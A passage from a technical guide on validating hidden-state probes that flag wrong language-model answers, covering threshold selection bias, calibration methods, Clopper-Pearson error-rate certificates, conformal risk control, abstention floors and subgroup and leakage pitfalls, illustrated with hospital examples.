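A developer may try every layer, several tokens, a few prompt formats, different penalties on large weights (called regularisation) and more than one formula for the score. Suppose K of these options are equally good and the developer reports the one with the highest AUROC. The expected overstatement is roughly

σ × √(1 − r) × m,

where σ is the standard error of each AUROC, r is the correlation between the options' random errors, and m is the average highest value in K draws from a standard bell curve (about 1.5 for 10 draws and 2.1 for 32). With 20 wrong and 180 correct answers, and a true AUROC of 0.75, σ is 0.057. If 32 layers had unrelated errors, the best would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.87. Neighbouring layers contain much the same information and the developer tests them on the same answers, so r is high. With r at 0.9, the best layer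 would appear to reach 0.79.

Published measurements of this effect vary widely. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer by its test score, rather than on separate validation data, raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also reversed the conclusion about whether the chosen layer beat the model's output layer. One of their test sets had only four people, so chance could have had a large effect on its results.

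With more data, the effect can be tiny. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that reporting the best of 12 layers inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Grounding Probes* reports that it used its test set of 2,700 responses to choose the weight for combining two scores, which raised AUROC by 0.0004 over equal weighting. It also used the test set to choose the number of components kept from each hidden state, but did not measure the effect of that choice. For two models, *The Confidence Manifold* compared ordinary cross-validation with a stricter version that chooses settings separately, and the results differed by only 0.005 and 0.026.

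Selection bias is therefore a small concern for a probe tested on hundreds of errors with a few similar layers to choose from, but a serious one for a hospital with 20 errors and a long list of settings to try. A developer can avoid picking a single layer by averaging several good ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did this with the five layers that scored best within the training data. Across three models and three datasets of at least 4,000 examples, averaging the layers gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer picked with hindsight.

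Separate validation data prevent this bias but do not guarantee a good choice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, and both probes gave weak or near-chance results on most of the evaluations. The paper used role-play data to select layers 22 and 36 instead. Even a large validation set needs answers that resemble those in real use.

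### Similar AUROC, different flags

Two versions of a probe can have the same AUROC but flag different answers. The best available example uses data from patients rather than language models. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used the records of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 19% of whom had one. They fitted five kinds of model to the same six facts about each patient, then flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 2%, a threshold doctors commonly use for this condition.

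| Method | AUROC | Patients with a clot flagged | Patients without a clot flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 69% |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.84 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 25% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 81% | 19% |

Ridge regression is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a kind of penalty that many probes also use. The penalty pulls predictions towards the average. The model still ranked patients as well as before, but the 2% threshold no longer separated them because no patient's predicted risk fell below it. One patient had a predicted risk of 1.1% from logistic regression, 2.8% from ridge regression and 10% from the support vector machine, so whether to investigate would have depended on the method.

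Poor calibration explains only some of these differences. Logistic regression and the neural network were both well calibrated overall, but one flagged 98% of clots and the other 82% because their estimates differed for people near the threshold.

A developer could set a separate threshold for each version of a probe so that every version catches, say, 80 of 100 errors. Two versions might still have only 60 of those errors in common. An update could then miss 20 errors that the old version caught, even though no overall statistic changed. Some evidence suggests that refitted probes rely on different inputs. When Lee and colleagues picked out the 20 most useful neurons using different parts of the same data, only 4 appeared every time.

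Yusufujiang and colleagues compared different methods on one set of patients, so their results don't show how much a single kind of probe would change when refitted on new answers. A developer can measure this by refitting the probe on many random resamples of the training answers and counting how often each new answer's flag changes. Answers whose flags change often are good candidates for human review, and averaging the scores of several refitted probes should make the flags more stable.

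### A threshold tuned on the data that shaped the score

A severe threshold failure in recent work had little to do with small samples. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects coughs in audio recordings and often mistakes speech for coughing. To catch these mistakes, they measured how far each recording's hidden state was from the average hidden state of correctly detected coughs, using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The system would reject any detection whose distance was above a threshold.

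The recordings were split into a validation half and a test half, with 12,161 in the test half. On the validation half, the best threshold was 39.5. It gave an F1 of 82.0%, a score that combines the share of detections that are right with the share of coughs detected. On the test half, the same threshold gave an F1 of 34.3%, because the share of coughs detected fell from 71.1% to 21.3%.

This happened because they had also used the validation coughs to compute the average and the adjustment. Those coughs were close to the reference partly because it was computed from them. Their average distance from it was 30.8, compared with 44.7 for new coughs, so a threshold of 39.5 rejected most of the new ones.

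Standard statistics predicts this drop even if the halves do not differ, although Solkhan and colleagues treat it as a sign that thresholds do not transfer between datasets. If each hidden state has p numbers and the reference is computed from n coughs, the average squared distance is about p for those coughs and about pn/(n − p) for new ones. An average distance of 30.8 implies that p is close to 1,000. The test half contained 1,899 correctly detected coughs before this filter, and n was probably similar. The formula then predicts an average distance of about 45 for new coughs, which is almost exactly the measured value.

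The ranking generalized much better than the threshold. On the test half, the distance still separated real coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.86.

Reusing data in this way is even riskier for a correctness probe. A probe that reads a hidden state with 4,096 numbers can perfectly separate a few hundred training answers, whatever their labels. The wrong answers in the training set then get very low scores, and a threshold that catches 90% of them will be too low to catch 90% of new ones. The team needs to set the threshold using scores for answers that were not used to train the probe.

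### Ways to avoid or correct the bias

The most direct solution is to choose the threshold without using any labels, for example by deriving it from the harm each outcome causes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for suspected ovarian cancer, where harm is the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. This is 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected cancer and 5% for unnecessary surgery. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, and surgery is worthwhile at any risk above 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. In the paper's data, this threshold caught 98% of cancers, while the threshold that minimised the number of mistakes, 31%, caught 88%.

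A threshold based on how much each kind of error matters works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. The 2% threshold in the blood-clot study also came from clinical priorities, and two of the five methods flagged everyone at that threshold. The hospital still needs labelled answers to calibrate the score, but fitting a simple correction with one or two parameters is less affected by chance than searching over thresholds.

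A team can also set the threshold by workload. If staff can review 20% of answers, the team can take a few thousand recent ungraded answers and set the threshold at the score that 20% of them fall below. This requires no labelling, so the team can use all its labelled errors to measure the detection rate.

When the team does need labels to choose the threshold, out-of-fold scores let it use every labelled answer for both training and choosing the threshold. The team divides the labelled answers into, for example, five groups, trains a probe on four of them, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every answer has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. It then uses these scores to set the threshold. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) set thresholds this way in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* for probes that detect a wrong number planted earlier in a chain of arithmetic. This procedure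 would have prevented the collapse in the cough study.

Related answers have to stay in the same group, or the probe will have seen something close to the test answer. When Goel and colleagues kept every version of a problem together, AUROC changed by at most 0.003, but sampled answers or several questions about one patient could matter more. (Their probes detected the planted error almost perfectly, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.)

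Out-of-fold scores do not remove the bias that Levis and colleagues measured. If the team picks the best threshold on these scores and reports the detection rate on the same scores, chance still inflates the rate. The threshold also comes from the scores of five temporary probes, while the deployed probe is usually a sixth, trained on all the answers, and its scores may be distributed differently.

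Averaging thresholds across training groups does little to reduce this bias. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with liver disease, averaged ten thresholds, each chosen on 90% of the patients. The mean differed from the full-sample threshold by only 0.001, which the paper presents as evidence that the threshold was not overfitted. But any two of the ten training groups shared about 89% of their patients, so their thresholds would tend to agree even if all of them were wrong for new patients.

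Nested cross-validation gives a fairer estimate of how many errors the signal catches. The team sets aside one group, makes every choice (weights, layer, penalty and threshold) using only the others, and counts the errors caught in the group it set aside. It repeats this for each group and adds up the counts. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested the method on pure noise, where no classifier can really beat 50% accuracy. Ordinary cross-validation, with settings and inputs chosen on all the data, gave results well above 50% in small samples and was still biased with 1,000 examples. Nested cross-validation was unbiased at every sample size tested, as was a simple split into training and test data.

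Choosing the inputs on the pooled data caused more bias in their simulations than tuning the classifier's settings. A developer who uses all the labelled answers to find the 100 most informative neurons before cross-validating has therefore already introduced the larger bias.

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure works on average, but the hospital will use one particular probe with one particular threshold. It also doesn't make the estimate any less uncertain if the sample has only 20 wrong answers.

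A bootstrap correction estimates the optimism and subtracts it. The team draws a random sample with replacement from its own answers, repeats every choice on that sample, and compares how the resulting probe and threshold perform on the sample and on the original answers. The average difference over a few hundred draws is the estimated optimism. Levis and colleagues suggest this method but did not test it, and they say it still needs testing in screening research. It should work reasonably well for choosing a threshold on a fixed score. It is less reliable for a probe with thousands of weights, because each draw contains about 63% of the original answers, and a probe that has memorised them will look too good on the original set as well.

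The strongest evidence comes from a final set of answers that the team does not use until the signal is final. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tuned its thresholds on development data and kept 5,000 other examples only for testing. Wrong answers in the final set cannot be used to build the signal. A team with 200 wrong answers could use about 60 to set the threshold and 140 to test it, but a team with 40 would have too few to do either well. If the team dislikes the result, changes the threshold and tests again, the final set has become a calibration set, unless the team planned to test several thresholds and corrected its error bounds for that.

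### Fitting probabilities with few errors

A team that wants to use a threshold based on costs first has to turn scores into probabilities, and the two standard methods fail in different ways when errors are scarce. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a and b, in

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the score and p is the chance that the answer is correct. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, this S-shaped curve is exactly right. All the labelled answers help to fit the same two numbers, so the estimates are fairly stable. If the true relationship has another shape, however, the curve will be wrong in places no matter how many labels the team collects. The support vector machine in the blood-clot study got its probabilities from a second regression of this general kind, and even with 1,146 cases it gave no patient a risk below 2%.

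Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. It divides the scores into steps and assigns each step its share of correct answers, merging neighbouring steps whenever the higher one would have a lower share. It can follow any rising curve given enough data, but on a small sample some steps contain few errors or none.

Suppose 20 of 200 answers are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.75, the 30 highest-scoring answers would all be correct in more than half of such sets. Isotonic regression would then estimate a zero chance of error for every new answer that scores as high. But finding no errors in 30 answers is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%. A hospital that considers a missed error 20 times as bad as a needless review wants to check any answer with at least a 4.8% chance of being wrong, and these labels cannot show whether the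 top answers' error rate is above or below 4.8%.

With a few dozen errors, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice. Mishra and colleagues' results on 100 answers are consistent with this, since the more flexible correction they tried did worse. Isotonic regression becomes a good option once there are hundreds of errors, with a fair number of them near the threshold. With either method, the team has to check calibration on answers that weren't used for fitting. Isotonic regression always looks perfectly calibrated on its fitting data, because each step's probability is the share of correct answers in that step.

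The threshold also has to be chosen using the final version of the probabilities. After Solkhan and colleagues recalibrated their cough model, it missed many real coughs at the old threshold of 0.7, and the best threshold on validation data moved to 0.54.

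## Guarantees on the error rate of released answers

A hospital would like to say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the answers it releases are wrong. The 5% is the target error rate, α. The 95% refers to the method for choosing the release threshold. If many hospitals each applied this method to their own labelled sample of answers, at most one in 20 would get a threshold whose true error rate among released answers is above α. This permitted failure rate is δ.

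Unlike a detection rate, a guarantee on the error rate of released answers depends only on those answers, most of which are correct. It is therefore easier to establish when errors are rare. But if a model is wrong on 2% of questions, a hospital can meet a 5% target by releasing every answer, so a guarantee at 5% is no evidence that the signal works. The signal is needed only when the target is below the model's overall error rate.

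### The exact bound

Suppose a team fixed its threshold in advance, n of its labelled answers score above it, and none of those is wrong. If the true error rate among released answers is R, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ. If R were above α, that chance would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. The team therefore needs enough answers to make (1 − α)ⁿ no larger than δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

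At 95% confidence, this takes 59 error-free released answers for a target of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

If e of the n released answers are wrong, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the upper limit U is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0 to e.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, a one-sided version of the exact intervals used earlier for detection rates. The team can make its claim if U is at most α. The table shows how many released answers are needed for this at 95% confidence.

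| Errors among the released answers | Needed for a 5% target | Needed for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest sample is a poor choice because a single error fails the test. If the true error rate among released answers is 1%, a sample of 59 passes the 5% test only 55% of the time. A sample of 208, which allows up to five errors, passes 98% of the time.

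These are also counts of released answers, which are only some of the answers a team has to label. In the earlier example, the signal with an AUROC of 0.75 released 345 of 1,000 answers, and 2.9% of those were wrong. To have about an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below 5%, the team would need roughly 600 released answers, so it would have to label about 1,700 in total.

### Trying many thresholds

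The bound assumes a single threshold, fixed in advance. Suppose a team tries 20 thresholds, and the true error rate at every one is slightly above 5%. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. The tests share most of their answers, so the real chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

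The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound may fail at most 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. The team can then choose any threshold that passes. However, meeting a 5% error target takes 117 error-free answers instead of 59.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order lets the team test each one at the full 5%. The team starts with a high threshold, moves to the next one down after each pass, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. For this bound to hold, the team has to fix the sequence before seeing the labels and stop at the first failure. The first threshold also has to release enough answers. If it releases only 30, it cannot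 pass a 5% test even with no errors, and the procedure ends there.

A team with more labeled answers can choose the threshold on one set and test only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that this test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

### One procedure, step by step

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a procedure that works with any score. Their own score measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning, but a probe's score would do as well. With higher scores meaning "more likely correct", the steps are:

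1. Fix the model, the prompt and the score. Choose α, δ and a list of K thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.
2. Collect calibration questions like those the system will face. Have the model answer them, score each answer and grade it.
3. For each threshold, count the answers that would be released (n) and the errors among them (e).
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for each threshold, using δ/K in place of δ.
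5. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is at most α, use the one that releases the most answers.
6. If no threshold passes, report that the target is unattainable and release nothing.

Suppose a team labels 1,000 answers and tries 20 thresholds with a 5% target. One threshold releases 500 answers, 11 of them wrong, for a measured error rate of 2.2%. Its upper limit, corrected for trying 20 thresholds, is about 4.7%, so it passes. The next lower threshold releases 600 answers, 18 of them wrong, for a measured rate of 3%. Its corrected upper limit is 5.5%, so it fails. If the team had committed to that threshold alone, the upper limit would have been 4.4% and the team could have released the extra 100 answers.

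Dong and Shinnou prove that these steps work, but their experiments use a different version. The code tests every calibration score as a possible threshold, at the full δ, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. They call this fixed-order testing, but the published algorithm does not stop at the first failure, so their proof does not cover the reported results. The average results look good. For example, on one set of commonsense questions with a 10% target, the mean error rate among released answers was between 7% and 9% for all seven models. However, the paper does not report how often the error rate at an individual threshold exceeded the target, which is what the guarantee is supposed to limit.

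Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, use the same kind of uncorrected scan but say that it gives no guarantee. Their system checks claims about which of two objects in a picture is on the left. With a target error rate of 10% and bounds set at 90% confidence, between 76.3% and 85.7% of test splits met the target, depending on the model and dataset. These figures include splits in which the system released no answers. The shortfall from 90% is not all due to the scan, because the error rate on a small test split can exceed 10% by chance even when the true rate is lower. But the results show why a bound that is valid for one threshold should not be quoted for a threshold chosen as the best of many.

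### Guarantees that only hold on average

Conformal risk control is a popular method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, defines it as a bound on the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration set and the new question. The loss for each question is a number from 0 to 1, for example 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

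(total loss on the n calibration questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next question. With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 5%, the system may release up to 49 wrong answers in the calibration set. A 95% confidence bound on the same quantity, at a threshold fixed in advance, would allow only 38.

The difference matters because each hospital uses one threshold, not an average. Suppose ten hospitals each calibrate their own system, and nine end up with an error rate of 4% and the tenth with 14%. The average is 5%, which satisfies a 5% guarantee on the average, but patients at the tenth hospital still face a 14% error rate. A high-confidence bound limits how many hospitals exceed the target, but not by how much.

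The standard method also needs a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Wrong answers released as a share of all questions have this property, since a stricter threshold can only remove some of them. But the error rate among released answers can rise. If 5 of 100 released answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes ten correct ones, the rate goes from 5% to 5.6%. Angelopoulos notes that the guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for losses without this property. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier method exceeds its target even on average. That method scans all thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that looks safe.

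The repairs add an allowance for the search over thresholds. Angelopoulos bases it on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration answer is removed. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the allowance grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. Wang and colleagues note that such an allowance must be divided by the share of answers released. If the system releases 10% of answers, an extra 0.5 percentage points of expected loss becomes 5 points on the released-answer error rate.

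A method's name does not show which guarantee the method gives. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) both use "conformal risk control" for high-confidence bounds on a chosen threshold. A buyer should look for a stated δ and check what the probability refers to.

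Some conformal methods limit the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that are flagged, rather than the error rate of released answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, calibrate using only questions the model answers correctly. For each new question, they compute the share of calibration questions that look at least as suspicious, and flag the question if that share is small enough. Limiting false alarms is useful for planning staff time, but the system could stay within the limit and still release most of the wrong answers.

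### Certificates that are almost never issued

A procedure can be valid and still release no answers. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) measured how often this happens with calibration sets small enough for experts to grade by hand. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems, with error rates from 9% to about 65%. Balaji graded about 37,000 solutions across the whole study and compared five signals, including a linear probe on hidden states and a score based on token probabilities. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems, with one solution per problem. The main procedure used Clopper-Pearson bounds at 90% confidence, corrected for up to 20 thresholds, and Balaji repeated it on 1,000 random splits.

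The table shows the probe's results when the target was three-quarters of the model's own error rate. "Certificate issued" is the share of splits in which at least one threshold passed. The last column averages over all splits, including those with no released answers.

| Model | Calibration problems | Target error rate | Certificate issued | Answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 48% | 38% | 6% |
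| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 12% | 62% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These targets are modest, and one allows almost half of the released answers to be wrong. Even so, only one model got a certificate more than half the time. The other signals did worse overall. Averaged across models, the probe released about three times as many answers at these targets as token probabilities did, which is evidence that hidden states can add practical value.

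With a 5% target, the average share of answers released was about 0.1% or less for every model and signal. The share was this low because, at 90% confidence with 20 thresholds, the procedure requires at least 104 released answers with no errors among them. Four of the models had fewer than 80 calibration problems, so even a perfect signal could not have met this requirement. The other three had 153 to 158, so all their errors would have had to fall in roughly the lowest third of the scores. Qwen3-4B made about 14 errors in its calibration set, and its probe, with an AUROC of 0.71, almost never ranked all of them that low.

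A different formula would not help much, because Clopper-Pearson is already as tight as any standard bound on the error count. Balaji also tried conformal selection, which compares each new answer with the wrong answers in the calibration set. With the target set at the model's own error rate, the method released no answers in 74% of trials on average. It needs many calibration errors, and Qwen3-8B made only six or seven.

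The guarantee also gives less protection when certificates are rare. A valid procedure may fail on at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, say 10%, but sets on which it releases nothing count as successes. If it issues a certificate only 5% of the time, every certificate it issues could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In general, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ divided by the chance of issuing one, capped at 1.

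Balaji showed this in a simulation in which the true error rates were known. With 78 calibration problems, an AUROC of 0.76, 22% of answers wrong and an 11% target error rate, the procedure issued a certificate on only 0.4% of calibration sets. Of those certificates, 69% were wrong, though the true error rate behind the wrong ones was typically only about 12%. Dong and Shinnou's results hint at the same effect. For one model with a 5% target, their procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate among released answers averaged 5.5% across those splits. A vendor who presents a certificate should therefore also say how often the procedure would have produced one.

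Balaji's improved procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with one that releases enough answers to pass the test. The thresholds come from training data, so they do not depend on the calibration labels. With a target of three-quarters of the model's error rate, the procedure issued certificates in 28% of splits instead of 10% and released 16% of answers instead of 5%, averaged over three signals.

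More labels help if the signal is good. In a simulation with 16% of answers wrong and a target error rate of 12%, the improved procedure needed about 200 labeled problems to issue a certificate most of the time, and about 500 to release half of the answers, when the signal's AUROC was 0.76. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to release half.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, got similar results with 200 calibration questions and the confidence that models state in words. Of 22 combinations of model and task, three received a certificate at a target error rate of 20%, and none did at 10%. In two of those three, the model was wrong on 8% and 12% of the test questions, so it would have met the target without any signal. Only the third, a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about popular misconceptions,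 needed the signal. It released 44% of its answers, with a measured error rate of 14%, compared with 21.5% for all answers.

### The abstention floor

Some targets require a system to withhold many answers even with unlimited data and a perfect signal. Let μ be the model's error rate on all questions (the error prevalence) and p the share of answers released. If the released answers meet the target, they contribute at most αp to the overall error rate. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, which happens when every one of them is wrong. So

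μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte calls this the abstention floor. In one of Kotte's examples, a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text has an average error of 24%. For a target of 10%, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. (Error in this task is one minus the F1 score, so an output can be partly wrong, but the formula is the same.) If 240 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a perfect signal would withhold 156 wrong answers and release the other 844, of which 84, or just under 10%, would be wrong.

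Real signals also withhold many correct answers. In the two-curve model, a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to withhold about 56% of answers to meet the same target. In the earlier example, with 10% of answers wrong and a 1% target, the floor is only 9%, but that signal had to withhold about 96%. The floor is therefore useful for quickly rejecting a plan, but not for predicting how many answers a system will release.

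Kotte also measured how often certificates were available in practice, using six models, eight datasets, six scores and targets from 5% to 20%. The best of three bounds certified 80 of 716 combinations. In 72 of these 80, the size of the error varied little between outputs, as in a task of filling in data fields where the average error was about 3%. The best bound certified only eight of the 628 combinations with more variable errors, which included factual questions and exam questions. Combining several scores into one added no certificates.

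A hospital can do this arithmetic with only a rough estimate of the error rate, before it pays for any further labelling. If the floor is higher than the share of answers its staff can review, the hospital needs a better model or a looser target, because a better probe won't lower the floor.

### What the guarantee assumes

The binomial formula assumes that calibration answers are independent draws from the questions the system will face in use, so 59 error-free answers from six patients do not support the 5% claim. The guarantee also no longer holds when the mix of questions changes. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, 14 of 16 produced error rates above the target.

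The labels have to be correct because the guarantee limits the share of released answers that the grader would call wrong. Random grading mistakes usually make the system too cautious. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks claims that models make about images, flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random raised the share of claims withheld from 25% to 77% and lowered the true error rate among released claims from 5.4% to below 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that judge other models' answers. With 20% of labels flipped, many of its set-ups released almost nothing.

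When the target error rate is strict, even a few grading errors can make a good signal fail. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, a signal that releases only correct answers will still fail the 299-answer test 95% of the time, because the grader will mark at least one answer wrong.

Systematic grading mistakes are more dangerous. If the grader misses half of the errors, perhaps because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, a certified 5% error rate could actually be 10%. More labels from the same grader would only make the team more confident in the wrong number. A guarantee based on automatic grading therefore requires experts to check released answers that the grader accepted.

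An error-rate guarantee also applies only to the system that was calibrated. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* states that its guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating an answer to selecting it. The correctness signal and the model's sampling settings therefore have to stay fixed after calibration. A vendor that updates the model has to calibrate again, even if the new model is more accurate.

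Using the signal in a new way also counts as a change. For example, a developer might have the model write several answers and release the one with the highest score, but this favours wrong answers that happen to score well. Balaji tested this method with 32 solutions per problem. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, in the few trials where a certificate was issued, the error rate among released answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to select the calibration answers in the same way, which left almost nothing to release in most of Balaji's tests.

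### One patient group

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all released answers. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong. The overall error rate is 4%, which meets a 5% target. But if 100 of the answers are about children and 20 of those are wrong, the error rate is 20% for answers about children and 2.2% for the rest.

Medical studies have found this kind of imbalance with a related method, which gives a set or range of possible results that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set that share at 90% and met it overall. The set contained the true result for 99% of people aged 18 to 39, but for only 82% of people over 60, who are at the highest risk. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is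 a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that results for the highest-risk group fell below the chosen share in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, although the overall results met it every time. The shortfall was concentrated in groups defined by clinical risk, so a check by sex alone could miss it.

Calibrating each group separately remedies this, but it takes more labels and releases fewer answers. To certify an error rate of at most 5% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, a team would need at least 104 released answers from each group, all correct, even if it tested only one threshold per group. In the cardiovascular study, separate calibration brought the over-60s up to 90% but raised the share of them referred to a clinician from 59% to 71%.

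Salem and colleagues tested group guarantees for language models on multiple-choice questions, grouped by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately, the error rate under a single overall threshold exceeded its target in up to 47% of trials. With separate, corrected thresholds, two models had no violations in 500 trials on a set of school science questions, but the share of answers released fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the same procedure released no answers for one of the two models.

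Groups with few patients may be impossible to certify. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration answers and apply a larger group's threshold to its questions. This is sensible, but it gives patients with rare conditions a guarantee calculated mostly from other people's questions. A hospital that cannot collect enough answers for such a group can still send all of the group's answers to a clinician.

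## What counts as independent validation

Every interval and guarantee so far applies only to new answers from the same source as the labelled ones. A hospital also wants to know whether a signal that worked on a developer's questions will work on the hospital's questions. Developers call many kinds of test "independent", but only some of them can show this. The table sorts these tests by what is new in each.

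| What is new in the test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answers: the model answers the old questions again | The score is stable from one run to the next | Any other question |
| The questions, which come from the same source | The signal works on questions of this kind | Other exams, topics and writers |
| The whole collection of questions | The signal does not depend on the habits of one exam | Real users |
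| The hospital or group of users | The signal and its threshold work there | The next hospital |
| The period: people asked the questions after the developer locked the signal | The signal survived the changes of that period | Later changes |

A good test is usually new in several of these ways at once. Most published results for probes come from tests on new questions from the same source as the training questions. This includes nearly every cross-validated AUROC, because cross-validation splits a single dataset.

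### Leaks

A test is independent only if nothing about the test answers influenced the signal beforehand. The obvious leak is a question that appears in both the training and the test data. Paraphrased questions are harder to spot, and Mishra and colleagues measured their effect. They trained probes on 400 exam questions in textbook wording, then tested the probes on reworded versions of those 400 and 100 others. Rewording seemed to lower AUROC by 0.053. On the 100 questions not used in training, it lowered AUROC by 0.095, so including the training questions in the test had hidden almost half of the drop.

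Two questions about one patient can leak in the same way, since they share a diagnosis, a drug list and often whole sentences from the record. Keeping related answers on the same side of the split doesn't always change the result. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each medical exam question, and a correctness probe scored about as well when all the answers to a question stayed together (0.727) as when they did not (0.721). But nobody can know in advance whether grouping will change the result, and it has no downside.

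Changing the layer, prompt or threshold after seeing the test results is also a leak. Outcomes can leak into the inputs too. The first version of a widely used sepsis model, discussed below, used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. The equivalent for a correctness signal would be letting graders see its flags.

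Another risk with public exam questions is that they may have been in the language model's training data, along with their answers, even if the probe was not trained on them. The model's hidden states may look different when it recalls a familiar exam question than when it works through a new patient's case.

### Style, specialty and exam

Most transfer tests change the topic, wording and source of the questions at once, so a poor result is hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues varied them separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. They asked four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether each answer was correct, and trained probes on the hidden states at the end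 of that prompt.

The probes were trained only on textbook prose. The table shows their mean AUROC on other material. The last column uses the two-curve model to convert each AUROC into a false-alarm rate, assuming the threshold has been reset to catch 90% of wrong answers.

| Test material | AUROC | Loss | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in textbook prose | 0.775 | | 58% |
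| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.75 | 0.03 | 62% |
| The three other writing styles | 0.68 | 0.10 | 73% |
| MMLU-medical, another exam collection | 0.65 | 0.12 | 77% |
| MedMCQA, the Indian entrance exams | 0.56 | 0.21 | 86% |

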